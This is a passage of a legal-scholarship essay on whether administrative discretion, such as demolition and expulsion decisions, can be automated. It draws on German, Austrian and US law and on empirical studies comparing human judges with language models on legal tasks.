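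Huq also sets a demanding standard by asking for a justification from first principles, which new human rights have not usually needed. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new rights have relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. By that standard, a widespread wish to have a human decide would give some support to a right to a human decision, even if philosophers could not derive that right from first principles.

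Two parts of Huq's own argument support a special rule for weighing. He observes that a human adds little when the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts, because nothing else the affected person says can change the result. This fits a contribution notice but not an expulsion, where all the circumstances count. He also argues that machines should not make decisions with an ethical or normative element, "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine". His critique therefore applies mainly to predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

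Huq's exclusion of weighing rests on the technical limits he saw in 2020, when the typical system learned from past data to predict one defined outcome. The question of whether a child's illness outweighs a robbery has no such outcome to predict. A language model does not need one to give an answer with reasons, so Huq's technical argument against letting machines weigh interests is weaker now. The arguments from legitimation and responsibility do not depend on those technical limits.

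## The argument that discretion can be programmed in advance

People who want programs to exercise discretion accept that somebody must weigh the interests and answer for the result, but they think an authority can do this once, in advance, for all ordinary cases. They start from the observation that an official who signs a demolition order may have decided very little herself. If her authority has a guideline on unlawful buildings, her superiors settled most of the matter when they issued it, and she only had to find the paragraph that applied to the house.

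### Discretion that authorities have already used

A self-binding guideline begins as an instruction from superiors to staff, and citizens cannot rely on it directly. Regular use makes it binding on the authority, because Article 3 of the Basic Law guarantees equality before the law. For example, an authority that has tolerated every unlawful shed under 20 square metres cannot demolish one because its owner was rude to staff.

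On this view, using a program to apply the guideline changes only the means of applying it. Österreichisches Parlament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to Austria's draft bill on automated decisions, rely on this reasoning. According to the notes, discretion does not rule out full automation from the outset, and the legal literature supports automating discretion where the administration can determine in advance how it will be used, for instance by ordinance or internal decree. For simply structured decisions, officials could define types of case in advance and programmers could build the software around them.

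Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, calls this process the "anticipation" of discretion. Her example is a hospital waiting list. For an algorithm to rank the patients, the authority has to make a single decision, applied to all of them, about how much age counts compared with the severity of an illness. Previously, a doctor or official considered this patient by patient.

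Etscheid (2018) argued in *Automatisierungspotenziale in der Verwaltung* that the absence of discretion is a poor test of what to automate. He thinks some procedures without discretion are unsuitable for automation, and that discretion makes automation technically harder but not impossible. Bavaria's parliament has since passed a modernisation act that in principle lets AI take discretionary decisions in every kind of administrative procedure, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Florian Herrmann, the minister in charge, named grants, public procurement, the licensing of markets and simple building permits as the most sensible first uses.

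Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, make a more general case from American law. Officials have to give a machine-learning system an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise, and they can change the specification or switch the system off. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that officials keep important discretion and that the algorithm is legally a measuring instrument. Food inspectors who use a thermometer to find the best temperature for storing fish do not delegate power to the thermometer. Similarly, a federal court let the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private company's audience figures when it applied limits on radio station ownership, because the commission still decided what served the public interest.

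The comparison with a thermometer works if there is one thing to measure. A demolition case involves several, including the state of the meadow and the loss of somebody's home, and the objective function must specify how much weight each gets relative to the others. Choosing those weights is weighing the interests. Coglianese and Lehr are right that a human does this, but the human does it while writing the specification.

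### Equality, delay and what makes a decision just

Supporters of programmed discretion think it would often be more just than the present system. Officials may treat similar cases differently, whereas a program gives two owners with the same entries the same answer. This argument is good but incomplete, because equality also requires an authority to treat relevantly different cases differently, and a program can do that only if it has an entry for the difference. A badly chosen rule also affects every owner to whom it applies, rather than only those whose cases one severe official decides.

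Those who argue that discretion can be programmed in advance also complain about delay. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, defended the bill by pointing to the time people lose to excessive forms and unnecessary waiting, according to APA-OTS's *Verfassungsausschuss beschließt umfassende Verwaltungsreform* (2026). Etscheid expects that German authorities will have to manage with fewer people because qualified staff are becoming scarce and pension costs are rising. A father who waits two years to learn whether he must leave the country can plan little in the meantime. In a building case, delay can change the weighing of interests, because an owner who hears nothing for years has more reason to rely on the authority's silence.

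These are real injustices, and defenders of human decisions tend to overlook them. But they count in favour of any faster procedure, including one with more officials if the authority can recruit them, and they do not show that a program's answer is right.

The argument rests on the view that whether a decision is just depends on the reasons for it, its result and whether the person affected can challenge it, regardless of who or what made it. American constitutional law comes close to this view in the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case on disability benefits. Courts applying the test balance the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and the government's interest, including the cost of further safeguards. Coglianese and Lehr see no reason in principle why an automated decision should fail this test. Much depends on the system's error rate, which officials can estimate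 on test data before they introduce it.

The court in *Mathews* accepted a procedure in which 3.3 per cent of decisions were reversed on appeal. Another court called a reversal rate of 74.6 per cent "unacceptably high". Between those figures, the case law is inconsistent. One court considered 18.96 per cent a slight risk, while a judge in another case considered 11.67 per cent a high one. Coglianese and Lehr add that counting reversals understates the number of errors, because some people with good grounds never appeal.

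Coglianese and Lai stress in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human judgement has its own well-documented errors and biases. Herrmann made the same point in Bavaria's parliament, noting that officials also make decisions that fail in court. A fair assessment therefore compares an automated system with the officials an authority actually has.

Error rates are less useful for discretionary decisions, however, because counting errors requires knowing the right answers. A test can show how often a program misjudges whether a claimant is disabled, but two building authorities may lawfully decide the same demolition case differently, so there may be no single right answer to compare with the program's. For such decisions, the reasons matter more than the error rate.

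### A demolition guideline as a program

Under a hypothetical guideline for unlawful houses in open country, the authority normally orders their removal. It prefers partial removal where that is enough, tolerates buildings it has long known about, treats neighbouring buildings alike and gives residents more time to leave.

A programmer cannot use "a long time" or "neighbouring" as they stand. Someone has to replace them with yes-or-no conditions, and the result might be the first two columns of this table. The program works from top to bottom and stops at the first "yes".

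| Question | If yes | Weekend house | Widow's house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the building have a permit, or could it get one? | No order | No | No |
| Would removing a part make the rest lawful? | Order removal of that part | No | No |
| Do the authority's records show that it has known of the building for ten years? | No order | No | No |
| Are there three similar unlawful buildings within 300 metres that the authority has left alone? | Wait until there is a plan for the area | No | No |
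| None of these | Order full removal within 6 months, or 18 if it is someone's main home | 6 months | 18 months |

The weekend house is the ordinary case. Four years ago, a man built a 40-square-metre cabin on a protected meadow where no buildings are allowed. The authority first noticed it on an aerial photograph last spring, and there are no other buildings nearby. The program orders him to remove the cabin within six months and can give proper reasons: partial removal would not help, he could not have relied on any inaction by the authority, and nobody else has received better treatment. An official following the guideline would write much the same letter, and it is hard to say what her involvement would add.

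In the second case, an 84-year-old widow lives in a house that she and her husband built without a permit. The authority has known about it for seven years. She has since gone almost blind and can find her way around only because she learned the rooms while she could still see. Her daughter offers a binding agreement, with a deposit, that the family will remove the house at its own expense when her mother dies or moves into care.

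The program gives the widow 18 months. An official could accept the daughter's offer, because the meadow would be clear a few years later and few people would see the arrangement as encouragement to build illegally. The program cannot do this even if somebody enters the widow's blindness as a reason for leniency, because tolerating a house for the rest of a person's life is not among its possible results. Ferrari Zumbini observes that correcting a machine's error is difficult, and that thinking of a solution the machine does not offer is harder still. Adding a rule for blind residents afterwards would help only those in later cases.

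### Staying open to exceptions

The main legal objection follows from the widow's case. A guideline binds an authority only in ordinary cases, so the authority must remain willing to depart from it. An official who applies the ten-year threshold without asking whether the case is unusual has not fully used her discretion, and a court can annul the order for that reason. English law has a similar doctrine. Ferrari Zumbini explains that English courts may regard an excessively rigid algorithm as an unlawful "fettering" of discretion, because it substitutes a fixed rule for the individual assessment the statute calls for.

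The doctrine is based on a promise to the citizen that when parliament writes "may", every owner has the chance to argue that her house is different, even if nearly all of them turn out to be wrong. A program that cannot consider this argument takes that chance away from all of them, including the man with the cabin.

Supporters of automation can accept all this. Etscheid concedes that nobody can define a routine in advance for every conceivable case, let alone for those that are inconceivable but possible. They reply that the program need not decide such cases, as long as it passes them to an official. German courts already treat one outcome as normal under their concept of "intended" discretion. If that outcome is so clear, a program can apply it, and officials will have more time for the exceptions.

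### How tax offices sort returns

Tax administration has worked in this way for years. A tax return that qualifies for automatic assessment goes through several stages:

1. The taxpayer fills in the return. Under § 150(7) of the Tax Code, the form must include a field for information that, in her view, calls for an official.
2. If she has written something in this field, § 155(4) counts that as a reason for an official to deal with the return.
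3. The risk filter compares the other entries with its criteria. An official checks whatever it flags.
4. A random draw sends some of the remaining returns to officials for a full examination. Officials can also pick out returns themselves.
5. Everyone else receives an assessment that no official has seen.

A nurse with an income of €30,000 might claim €9,000 in travel costs because she works at two hospitals 90 kilometres apart. The filter may flag the claim as implausible. Even if it does not, an explanation in the free-text field will send her return to an official.

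The risk filter can respond only to circumstances its designers anticipated, but the free-text field lets the taxpayer raise others. The program only has to detect that the field is not empty, so it need not understand what she writes.

The random draw finds few of the cases that the other methods miss, but it lets the office estimate how many there are. Say 100,000 returns come in and 10,000 go to an official because of the filter or the field. Officials then examine 2 per cent of the other 90,000, which is 1,800 returns, and find 18 that should have had individual treatment. That is 1 per cent, so probably about 900 of the 90,000 should have had it, and some 880 of those went through unnoticed. An estimate like this is useful for the regular reviews of the filter that § 88(5) of the Tax Code requires.

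Tax offices can tolerate some undetected mistakes, since most involve modest sums and under the same section they must take the economy of administration into account. A building authority would find it much harder to accept even a few houses demolished by mistake. It would also learn little from random checks, because if it issued 90 automatic orders a year, a 2 per cent sample would contain only one or two.

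A less obvious difference is that tax law consists largely of bound decisions, so the filter mainly checks for entries that may be false or incomplete. The widow's entries are all correct. Her case is unusual because the ordinary result would be wrong for her, and a filter that checks whether figures are plausible will not detect this.

### Recognising an unusual case before weighing it

Whether a fact makes a case atypical depends on how much it matters compared with everything else. The widow's blindness is important because she would lose her bearings in a new home, but it would hardly matter if the building were a shed she never entered. So the filter must roughly estimate the result of the weighing before anyone has done it.

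A statistical filter does not solve this problem, because it finds unusual cases whether or not what makes them unusual matters legally. It would flag a house with a round floor plan, which is rare but legally irrelevant, and could miss an owner's age, which may matter even though many owners of old houses are over 80. A language model could do better by reading the daughter's letter, detecting that her mother's blindness might change the result and passing the file on. But it would then already have compared the widow's interests with those of the public, if only roughly.

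A rough comparison may be enough, because the filter only has to detect whether a fact could matter, which is easier than deciding how much it matters. Similarly, an emergency nurse sorts patients before a doctor has diagnosed them, and only has to judge who might be seriously ill. To be safe, the filter should send too many cases to an official rather than too few.

The acceptable number of unusual cases left to the program depends on how much would be lost through a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a case is unusual enough for the program to get it wrong, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of an official's time. Sending the case to the official is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If a mistake in a tax case would lose €100 and half an hour of the official's time costs €30, the probability has to exceed 30 per cent. If a mistake in a demolition case would destroy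 a house worth €150,000 and a day of the official's time costs €500, the probability has to exceed one third of 1 per cent. These figures are invented, and the value of a house is a poor measure of what the widow would lose, but more realistic figures would only lower the threshold further.

In almost every demolition case, the chance of something unusual is at least one in 300. A careful filter would therefore send nearly all of these cases to an official, leaving little to automate. The reply works only if the decisions are numerous and the stakes are low, as in much of tax law.

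An authority might set the threshold higher to save on staff. Coglianese and Lehr mention that an agency can choose the ratio between an algorithm's two kinds of error, and that the cost of hearings could influence its choice. The authority would then be weighing owners' interests against its own budget, but the setting would look like a technical detail.

The obvious alternative is to let people decide for themselves whether their case needs a human. Etscheid suggests letting them object immediately and having a competent official promptly review the result, and the Austrian draft would also let them opt out of automation at the start without giving reasons. But the widow cannot read the letter that explains these options. An inspector who visited the house would notice her difficulty at once and could take the case out of the program, as tax officials can with a return. If an inspector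 visits every house, though, a human is still doing the first part of the weighing by judging whether each case is ordinary.

### Who weighs when the weighing happens in design

The table only partly supports the supporters' claim that a program leaves the weighing to the people who wrote the guideline. They wrote "a long time" and left officials to decide what that meant for a particular owner. Whoever put ten years into the program completed the weighing, and may have been an employee of a software company.

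Ferrari Zumbini gives a similar example from transport. A municipality asks a private company for an algorithm to improve its bus routes. The company has to know whether to reduce average travel times, save money or serve as much of the area as possible. Moving a stop by 900 metres might improve the network as a whole but make life harder for the people who used that stop. If the municipality accepts the only plan the algorithm produces, a technician has exercised the municipality's discretion, perhaps without realising it. Ferrari Zumbini considers this a break in the chain of democratic legitimation.

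The Austrian Constitutional Court has tried to prevent such a break. According to the explanatory notes, its decisions from 1980 and 1987 require the competent authority to have a determining influence on an automated decision. The authority can secure this influence by approving the program, provided the program leaves the computer staff nothing to decide. According to the notes, this implies that one official's approval can be enough for a rule-based program, because such a program fixes the result of every possible case in advance.

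That reasoning is sound for the ordinary case, but it assumes that the official understood what she was approving. She could read the table's four questions in a minute, but she would probably not foresee how they would apply to a blind widow, and a real program might have hundreds of conditions.

The notes are more cautious about machine learning, where nobody can predict each result exactly. They call for a documented test phase and information about the training data, and they would normally rule out systems that keep changing how they reach their results. If a language model were given the guideline in ordinary German, nobody would have to define "a long time" as a number. The model would interpret the phrase in each case, as an official does. The authority would then no longer be weighing the interests in advance, so it could not defend the result by saying it had already decided the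 matter.

People affected by a program need to know what choices it contains before they can contest them. An explicit rule can be better than an official in this respect, because the widow's lawyer can attack a ten-year threshold in writing but would struggle to prove that a particular caseworker tends to be strict. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, think that authorities can meet demands for transparency by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Etscheid also wants them to disclose the factors in the decision and their weights. His standard is more useful here, because a general description of the program would not reveal the threshold. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court went further and gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a welfare subsidy.

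Access alone does not help everyone. Coglianese and Lehr admit in their earlier article that few claimants or their lawyers could examine a machine-learning system without expert help. They propose that agencies settle the design in a public rulemaking procedure, with an expert committee or peer review, before they use the system to decide any cases. A German court can annul the order against the widow, but its judgment applies only to her order and does not change the program. Other owners benefit only if the authority acts on the judgment.

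Tax offices may not publish details of their risk filter if doing so would endanger the even and lawful assessment of taxes. This is understandable, because people who knew that the filter did not flag claims under a certain amount would keep their claims just below it. This concern carries little weight for a demolition program, because an owner can hardly manipulate how long the authority has known about his house. If he can, the authority should choose a better criterion.

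Legislators often know even less about a system than the people it affects, because they vote before anyone has designed it. When the Austrian bill was in committee, the opposition Greens asked which AI systems authorities would use, where these would run and who would control them. According to their press release, APA-OTS's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026), the only answer came from a member of the governing parties, who said the authorities would build their own. In Bavaria, the Green politician Johannes Becher called the new act a "blank cheque" for AI. Markus Saller of the Free Voters, who supported the act, warned against defining and regulating everything to death.

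Saller has a point, since a parliament cannot debate every threshold in every program. But the people who set the thresholds could publish them and submit the important ones to an elected body. Germany's transport ministry did something like this when it proposed moving the Aviation Office's internal scale for the drone fee into an ordinance that needs the Bundesrat's consent. Ferrari Zumbini suggests asking the supplier for several scenarios with different weights, so that the municipality has to choose between them. A building authority could run its rules on old files with thresholds of eight, ten and twelve years and show the district council which houses would have stayed under each. The councillors would then weigh the interests themselves, in public, but only for the kinds of case in the old files.

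## How well officials and machines weigh interests

An official may not notice that the widow is blind, and two officials who do notice may reach opposite conclusions. People who want a human to weigh the interests tend to picture an official who notices and thinks about what follows from it. Researchers have measured how much the result depends on who gets the file. Mostly since 2025, they have also given language models legal tasks that judges, experts or students had already done.

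### When only the official changes

If one father takes his sick daughter to every appointment and another has not seen his for years, justice in the individual case may require different decisions about their expulsion. This does not justify differences that arise only because a different official decides the same case. Ordinary statistics cannot separate the two kinds of difference, because no two files are identical.

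A single federal authority, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, makes the first decision on asylum applications throughout Germany, so the result should not depend on the state in which the applicant lives. *Dezentraler Asylvollzug diskriminiert* (Riedel and Schneider 2017) compared recognition rates across the 16 states for 2010 to 2015. According to *The Asylum Lottery* (Schneider and Riedel 2017), the rates differed so much that unequal treatment of applicants with similar backgrounds and reasons for fleeing was "highly likely".

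The cautious wording is right because a recognition rate averages over many files, and one state may have received stronger claims than another from people of the same nationality. The comparison therefore makes unequal treatment probable but does not identify any applicant who suffered from it.

In a follow-up study, Schneider, Nadine Segadlo and Miriam Leue found that the decisions of administrative courts and interior ministries also differ widely between states, according to the University of Konstanz's *Inequalities pervade the entire federal asylum process*. This makes it less likely that appeals even out the differences between officials' decisions. Schneider later studied the reasons for the differences with Lidwina Gundacker and Yuliya Kosyakova. They found that Muslim applicants had a systematically lower chance of protection than others, but found no direct influence of the current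 state government's politics (Presseportal 2024).

In an analysis published by the Berlin think tank Das Progressive Zentrum (2024), Schneider's group examined how offices and courts treat people without German citizenship. The group attributes differences in the treatment of people with the same legal status largely to regional political conditions and decision-makers' political attitudes. This need not contradict the finding about state governments, since a region's political climate includes more than which party is in power. But the disparities are better established than their causes.

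Some regional variation is legitimate. Das Progressive Zentrum argues that decentralisation makes sense where people in different regions want different things from the state, such as different public investments. On that view, one district may reasonably be stricter than another about houses on open land, but that reasoning cannot justify differences over who counts as a refugee.

Asylum decisions also involve less weighing of interests than expulsions do. They should depend on whether the applicant's account is credible and on conditions in the home country. The German figures are therefore better evidence of how officials assess facts and apply open legal terms than of how they balance family life against public safety. Decisions that leave officials more choice might well vary more, but these studies did not measure that.

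American immigration courts provide firmer evidence because a clerk assigns applications to judges at random, so over many cases the judges in one court should receive a similar mix. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) reviews the best-known study of these courts, *Refugee Roulette*, which analysed about 140,000 of an initial 269,756 cases. Among the 23 Los Angeles judges who had each heard at least 50 cases with Chinese applicants, the rate of granting asylum ranged from 9 to 81 per cent. Among 23 Miami judges who heard Colombian applicants, it ranged from 5 to 88 per cent.

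Chance cannot explain a spread of this size. If all 23 judges in Los Angeles had the same underlying rate of 45 per cent and 50 cases each, chance would typically produce observed rates between about 31 and 59 per cent. Even without the highest and lowest judge in each city, the gap is still 50 percentage points in Los Angeles and 71 in Miami. Because cases are allocated at random, the spread shows that the judges differ, but not whether the judge at 9 per cent is too harsh, the judge at 81 per cent too lenient, or both.

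The cleanest test is to give several people the same file. German examiners have done this with student essays, whose marking is the standard example of a margin of appreciation. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. On average, the highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart, enough to turn a fail at 3 into a comfortable pass at 9. Only 42 per cent of marks fell within a point of the average for that answer. Two graders picked at random would differ by less, since the range compares the extremes of 23. But all the graders marked the same answers, so attention to the individual case cannot explain any of the difference.

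This evidence shows that having a human decide does not guarantee individual justice, though it does not prove that officials are incapable of it. It also shows that an applicant often cannot tell whether the outcome depended on the facts in the file or on the official who handled it. According to idw, a German science news service, Riedel and Schneider called for giving decision-makers less leeway and for monitoring individual staff members' decisions.

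### A war crimes appeal before judges and GPT-4o

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) is the most direct comparison between human judges and a language model. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a case that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

The case is an appeal by a senior officer convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question is whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. The researchers gave half the participants a precedent that supported the conviction and the other half one that supported reversing it. They also varied the defendant's character, which was meant to be legally irrelevant. He was either remorseful and later joined a reconciliation commission, or unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal.

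GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The reported differences between the groups imply roughly these shares of decisions upholding the conviction:

| Version of the case | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction | 98% | 92% | 65% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 76% | 60% | 86% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 77% | 56% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 77% | 93% |

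The judges reacted strongly to the defendant's character and, if anything, went against the precedent. Much like the students, GPT-4o followed the precedent and was hardly influenced by character. Posner and Saran call the model a competent but "formalistic" judge, one who applies legal rules and disregards everything else. This slightly overstates its formalism, because GPT-4o upheld about three in four convictions even when the precedent supported reversal. That was not necessarily an error, since the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, but a strict formalist would have reversed more often.

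It is hard to say whether the model judged better or worse than the humans. Posner and Saran lean towards worse, because nobody thinks that students make better judges than professionals. But experience may make judges better overall and still make them worse at ignoring a defendant's manners. The study also tested only 31 judges, who had just an hour for a case that would normally take far longer.

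Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with other settings and newer models, up to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In 12 of the 14 repetitions, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But Llama 4 Scout reacted to sympathy at both settings tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at one of its two settings. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the sympathy cues because it received summaries of the longest documents. That seems unlikely, because the cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

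The experiment's main limitation for German administrative law is that it tested whether a decision-maker can ignore an irrelevant fact, not whether it can give a relevant one the right weight. Remorse was supposed to be irrelevant to the officer's guilt. In an expulsion case, however, a man's conduct since his offence is relevant because it affects both the danger he poses and the interest in letting him stay. A model that disregarded this conduct would make the kind of mistake for which German courts annul decisions.

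### A rule and a standard

A second experiment bears more closely on the difference between a bound decision and an open one. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car driven by a friend, and the judge must decide which state's law governs her damages. Nebraska law gives her the full $750,000 for pain and similar harm, while Kansas law, as it stood in the experiment, caps such damages at $250,000.

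Half the versions take place before a Wyoming court, which follows a plain rule and applies the law of the place of the accident. The others take place before a South Dakota court, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. This open term is a standard, and it requires the judge to consider several connections together. The researchers took the correct answer under the standard to be the law of the common domicile, the state where the woman and her friend both lived.

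OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it in 52 per cent of cases. Other models' rates ranged from 100 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. Neither the judges' answers nor any model's clearly depended on which party was more sympathetic.

The judges' errors follow a pattern, although their low score resembles chance. They applied the Kansas cap in only 31 per cent of cases, while the expected answer called for it in 46 per cent. Many seem to have thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's damages by two thirds, and the standard gave them more room to act on this than the rule did. When the standard pointed to the cap and the injured woman was the more sympathetic party, only 18 per cent of the judges applied the cap, though each version had only a handful of judges.

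Posner and Saran doubt that all these decisions were wrong. The South Dakota standard lists other connections, such as the place of the injury, and they think it lets a judge depart from the law of the common domicile. One judge did so because the car, the medical treatment and an inherited property were all in Kansas. If that was a lawful use of the standard, the true gap between judges and GPT-5 is smaller than 48 percentage points.

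The perfect score is then also less impressive. GPT-5 decided 100 times under an open standard and chose the common domicile every time. It may have found the better answer, or it may have treated as fixed something that the law left open, like an official who follows a guideline without asking whether the case is unusual. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because it included no version in which the common domicile was clearly the wrong choice under the standard.

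### German public law examinations

Two benchmarks test models on German law. Both use examination cases that ask for a *Gutachten*, a structured opinion that identifies the relevant norms, applies them to the facts and reaches a conclusion.

Nagl and colleagues collected 596 such cases from civil, criminal and public law and tested 12 models. On the 581 cases that had appeared in a student law journal, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the pass mark in 83 per cent, GPT-5.4 in 78 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 76 per cent. These results are not comparable with those of human candidates in the first state examination, about 30 per cent of whom fail. Many of the cases were easier than that examination, a language model did the grading, and the published solutions may have been in the models' training data.

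*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 81 unpublished public-law cases from a Bavarian preparation course. Claude Opus 5 did best with 76.4 points out of 100, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 67.1. The next model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 43.8, and the median was about 30. The two leaders run on their providers' servers, so an authority that wanted to keep asylum or tax files on its own computers would need a model with published weights, and the best of those tested was DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

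The models' typical weakness was omission. Their solutions cited an average of 14.5 legal provisions, compared with 52 in the reference solution. Giving the models the text of nearly all the provisions in the reference solution raised scores by only two to six points, so most of the difficulty lay in recognizing what the case required. Omission is a serious fault when weighing interests, because a decision that overlooks a relevant interest is unlawful.

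Three smaller language models graded these essays, and no human examiner checked the marks. Claude Opus 5 regraded 21 essays and ranked them similarly, but it marked the better ones more strictly, apparently because it penalised invented norms and reversed conclusions more heavily. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and it is unclear from the benchmark whether this was because they were more thorough or because the graders preferred length.

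Sitting a law examination differs from an official's work in two further ways. The examination supplies the facts, so the candidate doesn't have to discover, for example, that a widow affected by the decision is blind. Public law candidates also often have to assess whether an authority's decision was lawful, which is a court's task. A model could therefore be excellent at spotting errors of discretion in a demolition order and still be a poor choice for deciding whether to issue one.

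All these models are now behind the leaders. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, while the strongest public models by December 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Low scores for older models are therefore weak evidence of what is possible now. Findings about how a model reacts to sympathy or to an open standard may not apply to newer models either, since these reactions differed considerably even between models of the same generation.

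### Proportionality and the need for support

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested weighing more directly by giving GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases before the European Court of Human Rights. In such cases, the court asks whether the state interfered with that freedom and, if so, whether the interference had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. The last step is a proportionality test much like the German one.

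Three advanced law students compared GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 cases with the court's own. The model almost always went through all four steps, and the students rated the analyses' thoroughness at 3.95 out of 5 without special instructions and 4.45 with a guide written by an expert. Its predictions of the outcome were little or no better than always answering "violation", which would have been right in the 77 per cent of cases where the court found one. GPT-5.4 was right in 77 to 82 per cent of cases, a difference of at most one case.

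The students found the proportionality step the weakest. One case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey. The court found the restriction on them proportionate because it accepted that, unlike published books, they could conceal messages from outside, and that checking large numbers of them would overburden the prison staff. GPT-5.4 missed this point, and its analysis of proportionality received 2 out of 5. Raina and colleagues think that the court relied on a tacit understanding of how a prison works. That is an example of the judgement that Kant thought no rule could supply, although a single example cannot show that models generally lack it.

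The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model, because the court had also read the parties' arguments. It may also have favoured the model, since about half of the cases appeared before the model's training data ended. With only 22 cases, five of them without a violation, the study could hardly have detected a moderate ability to predict the outcome.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared language models with physicians and psychologists on an ordinary administrative decision, whether to grant people a disability certificate entitling them to support. Changing the order of the information or the type of photograph in the file did not influence the decisions of either the experts or the models. The experts granted the benefit slightly more often than the models did.

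However, both groups made decisions about long-term support that did not match their own assessments of how well the person could function. This is a basic failure of weighing, because the decision did not follow from the considerations on which it was supposed to rest. It also counts against assuming that a machine would correct human inconsistency. A model trained on human texts may have learned the same inconsistency.

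### Wording and irrelevant facts

Describing the same facts more movingly should not change a decision. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional but irrelevant stories to decisions governed by rules and found almost no effect on the models. It compares studies using Cohen's *h*, a measure of the distance between two percentages. Human framing effects typically lie between 0.3 and 0.8. A value of 0.3 corresponds to a change from 50 to 65 per cent, and 0.8 to a change from 50 to about 86 per cent. Jurors show effects of 0.30 to 0.45 even when a judge has told them to ignore inadmissible evidence.

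The robustness was limited in the cases that matter most for discretion. It did not fully hold in ambiguous scenarios, and immigration cases with a strong emotional element produced small shifts. Other research has found that models react to the supposed source of a text or to moral framing. Resistance to emotional noise is therefore valuable, but a father's distress about losing his child can be legally relevant, and the experiment did not test whether the models gave it proper weight when it was.

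Instructions to a model can have unexpected effects. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account in the war crimes case, it upheld convictions more often and stopped reacting to the precedent. When they asked it to assess the judgment as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, it became harsher on the sympathetic defendant. An authority that rewrites one sentence of its instructions could therefore change its decisions without meaning to change its policy.

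Older models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, cited by Posner and Saran, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in hypothetical disputes, and some models' answers varied in up to half of the cases. GPT-5's 200 expected answers suggest considerable progress, at least on a question with a favoured answer, but they do not show how it would behave if the interests on both sides were nearly equal.

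### Scoring a decision without a right answer

A forecast can be checked against what later happens. New York law requires judges to decide on bail solely by the risk that the defendant will not return to court. A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, discussed by Posner and Saran, found that an algorithm predicted this risk so much better than judges that it could have reduced jailing by 41.9 per cent without an increase in crime. A similar tool might improve the forecast of further violence in an expulsion case, which is one of the values in Alexy's weight formula. It could not determine how much the child's illness counts against that danger, and the authority's judgment on that question cannot be checked against later events.

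When several outcomes are lawful, as in a demolition case, researchers have to score decisions on something other than correctness. Each substitute measure leaves out part of what makes the weighing of interests just.

The most common substitute is agreement with human judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared criminal sentences proposed by language models with the average of judges' sentences. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. The study acknowledges that the correct sentence is unknown, but infers that the models are closer to any plausible one.

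A model can be closer than individual judges to their average sentence without being closer to the just one. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 years, an average of 5. The judges deviate from that average by a mean of 2.4 years, while a model that proposes 6 years deviates by 1. But if 3 years would have been just, the model is off by 3 years, while the judges are off by a mean of 2.4 and four of the five are closer than the model. Closeness to the average is good evidence of a just decision only if the judges' errors cancel out, which they don't if the judges share a prejudice, such as one against Muslim applicants.

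A model that imitates judges can also imitate their habits. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a model that predicted asylum decisions with a score of 89.8 per cent on a common measure of accuracy. The score rose to 93.8 per cent when the researchers kept only six judges who were extremely generous or extremely strict. It rose because these judges were easier to predict, not because the model had learned more law.

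Consistency is easier to measure because it needs no benchmark. A researcher can submit the same file 100 times and count the different answers. But consistent answers can still be wrong. In the damages case, GPT-4.1 chose the law of the common domicile whatever the court's own law required, so it was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule. In discretionary decisions, the same answer for every file would be a bad sign, because it might mean that nothing in the file can change the result.

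Graders can assess the quality of the reasons instead, which suits German law because courts also review discretionary decisions through the reasons given for them. But good reasons may not be the real ones. The judges in the war crimes case never mentioned sympathy in their written explanations, although it evidently influenced them. When GPT-4o was told to decide according to five judicial philosophies, it adapted its explanation each time but always upheld the conviction.

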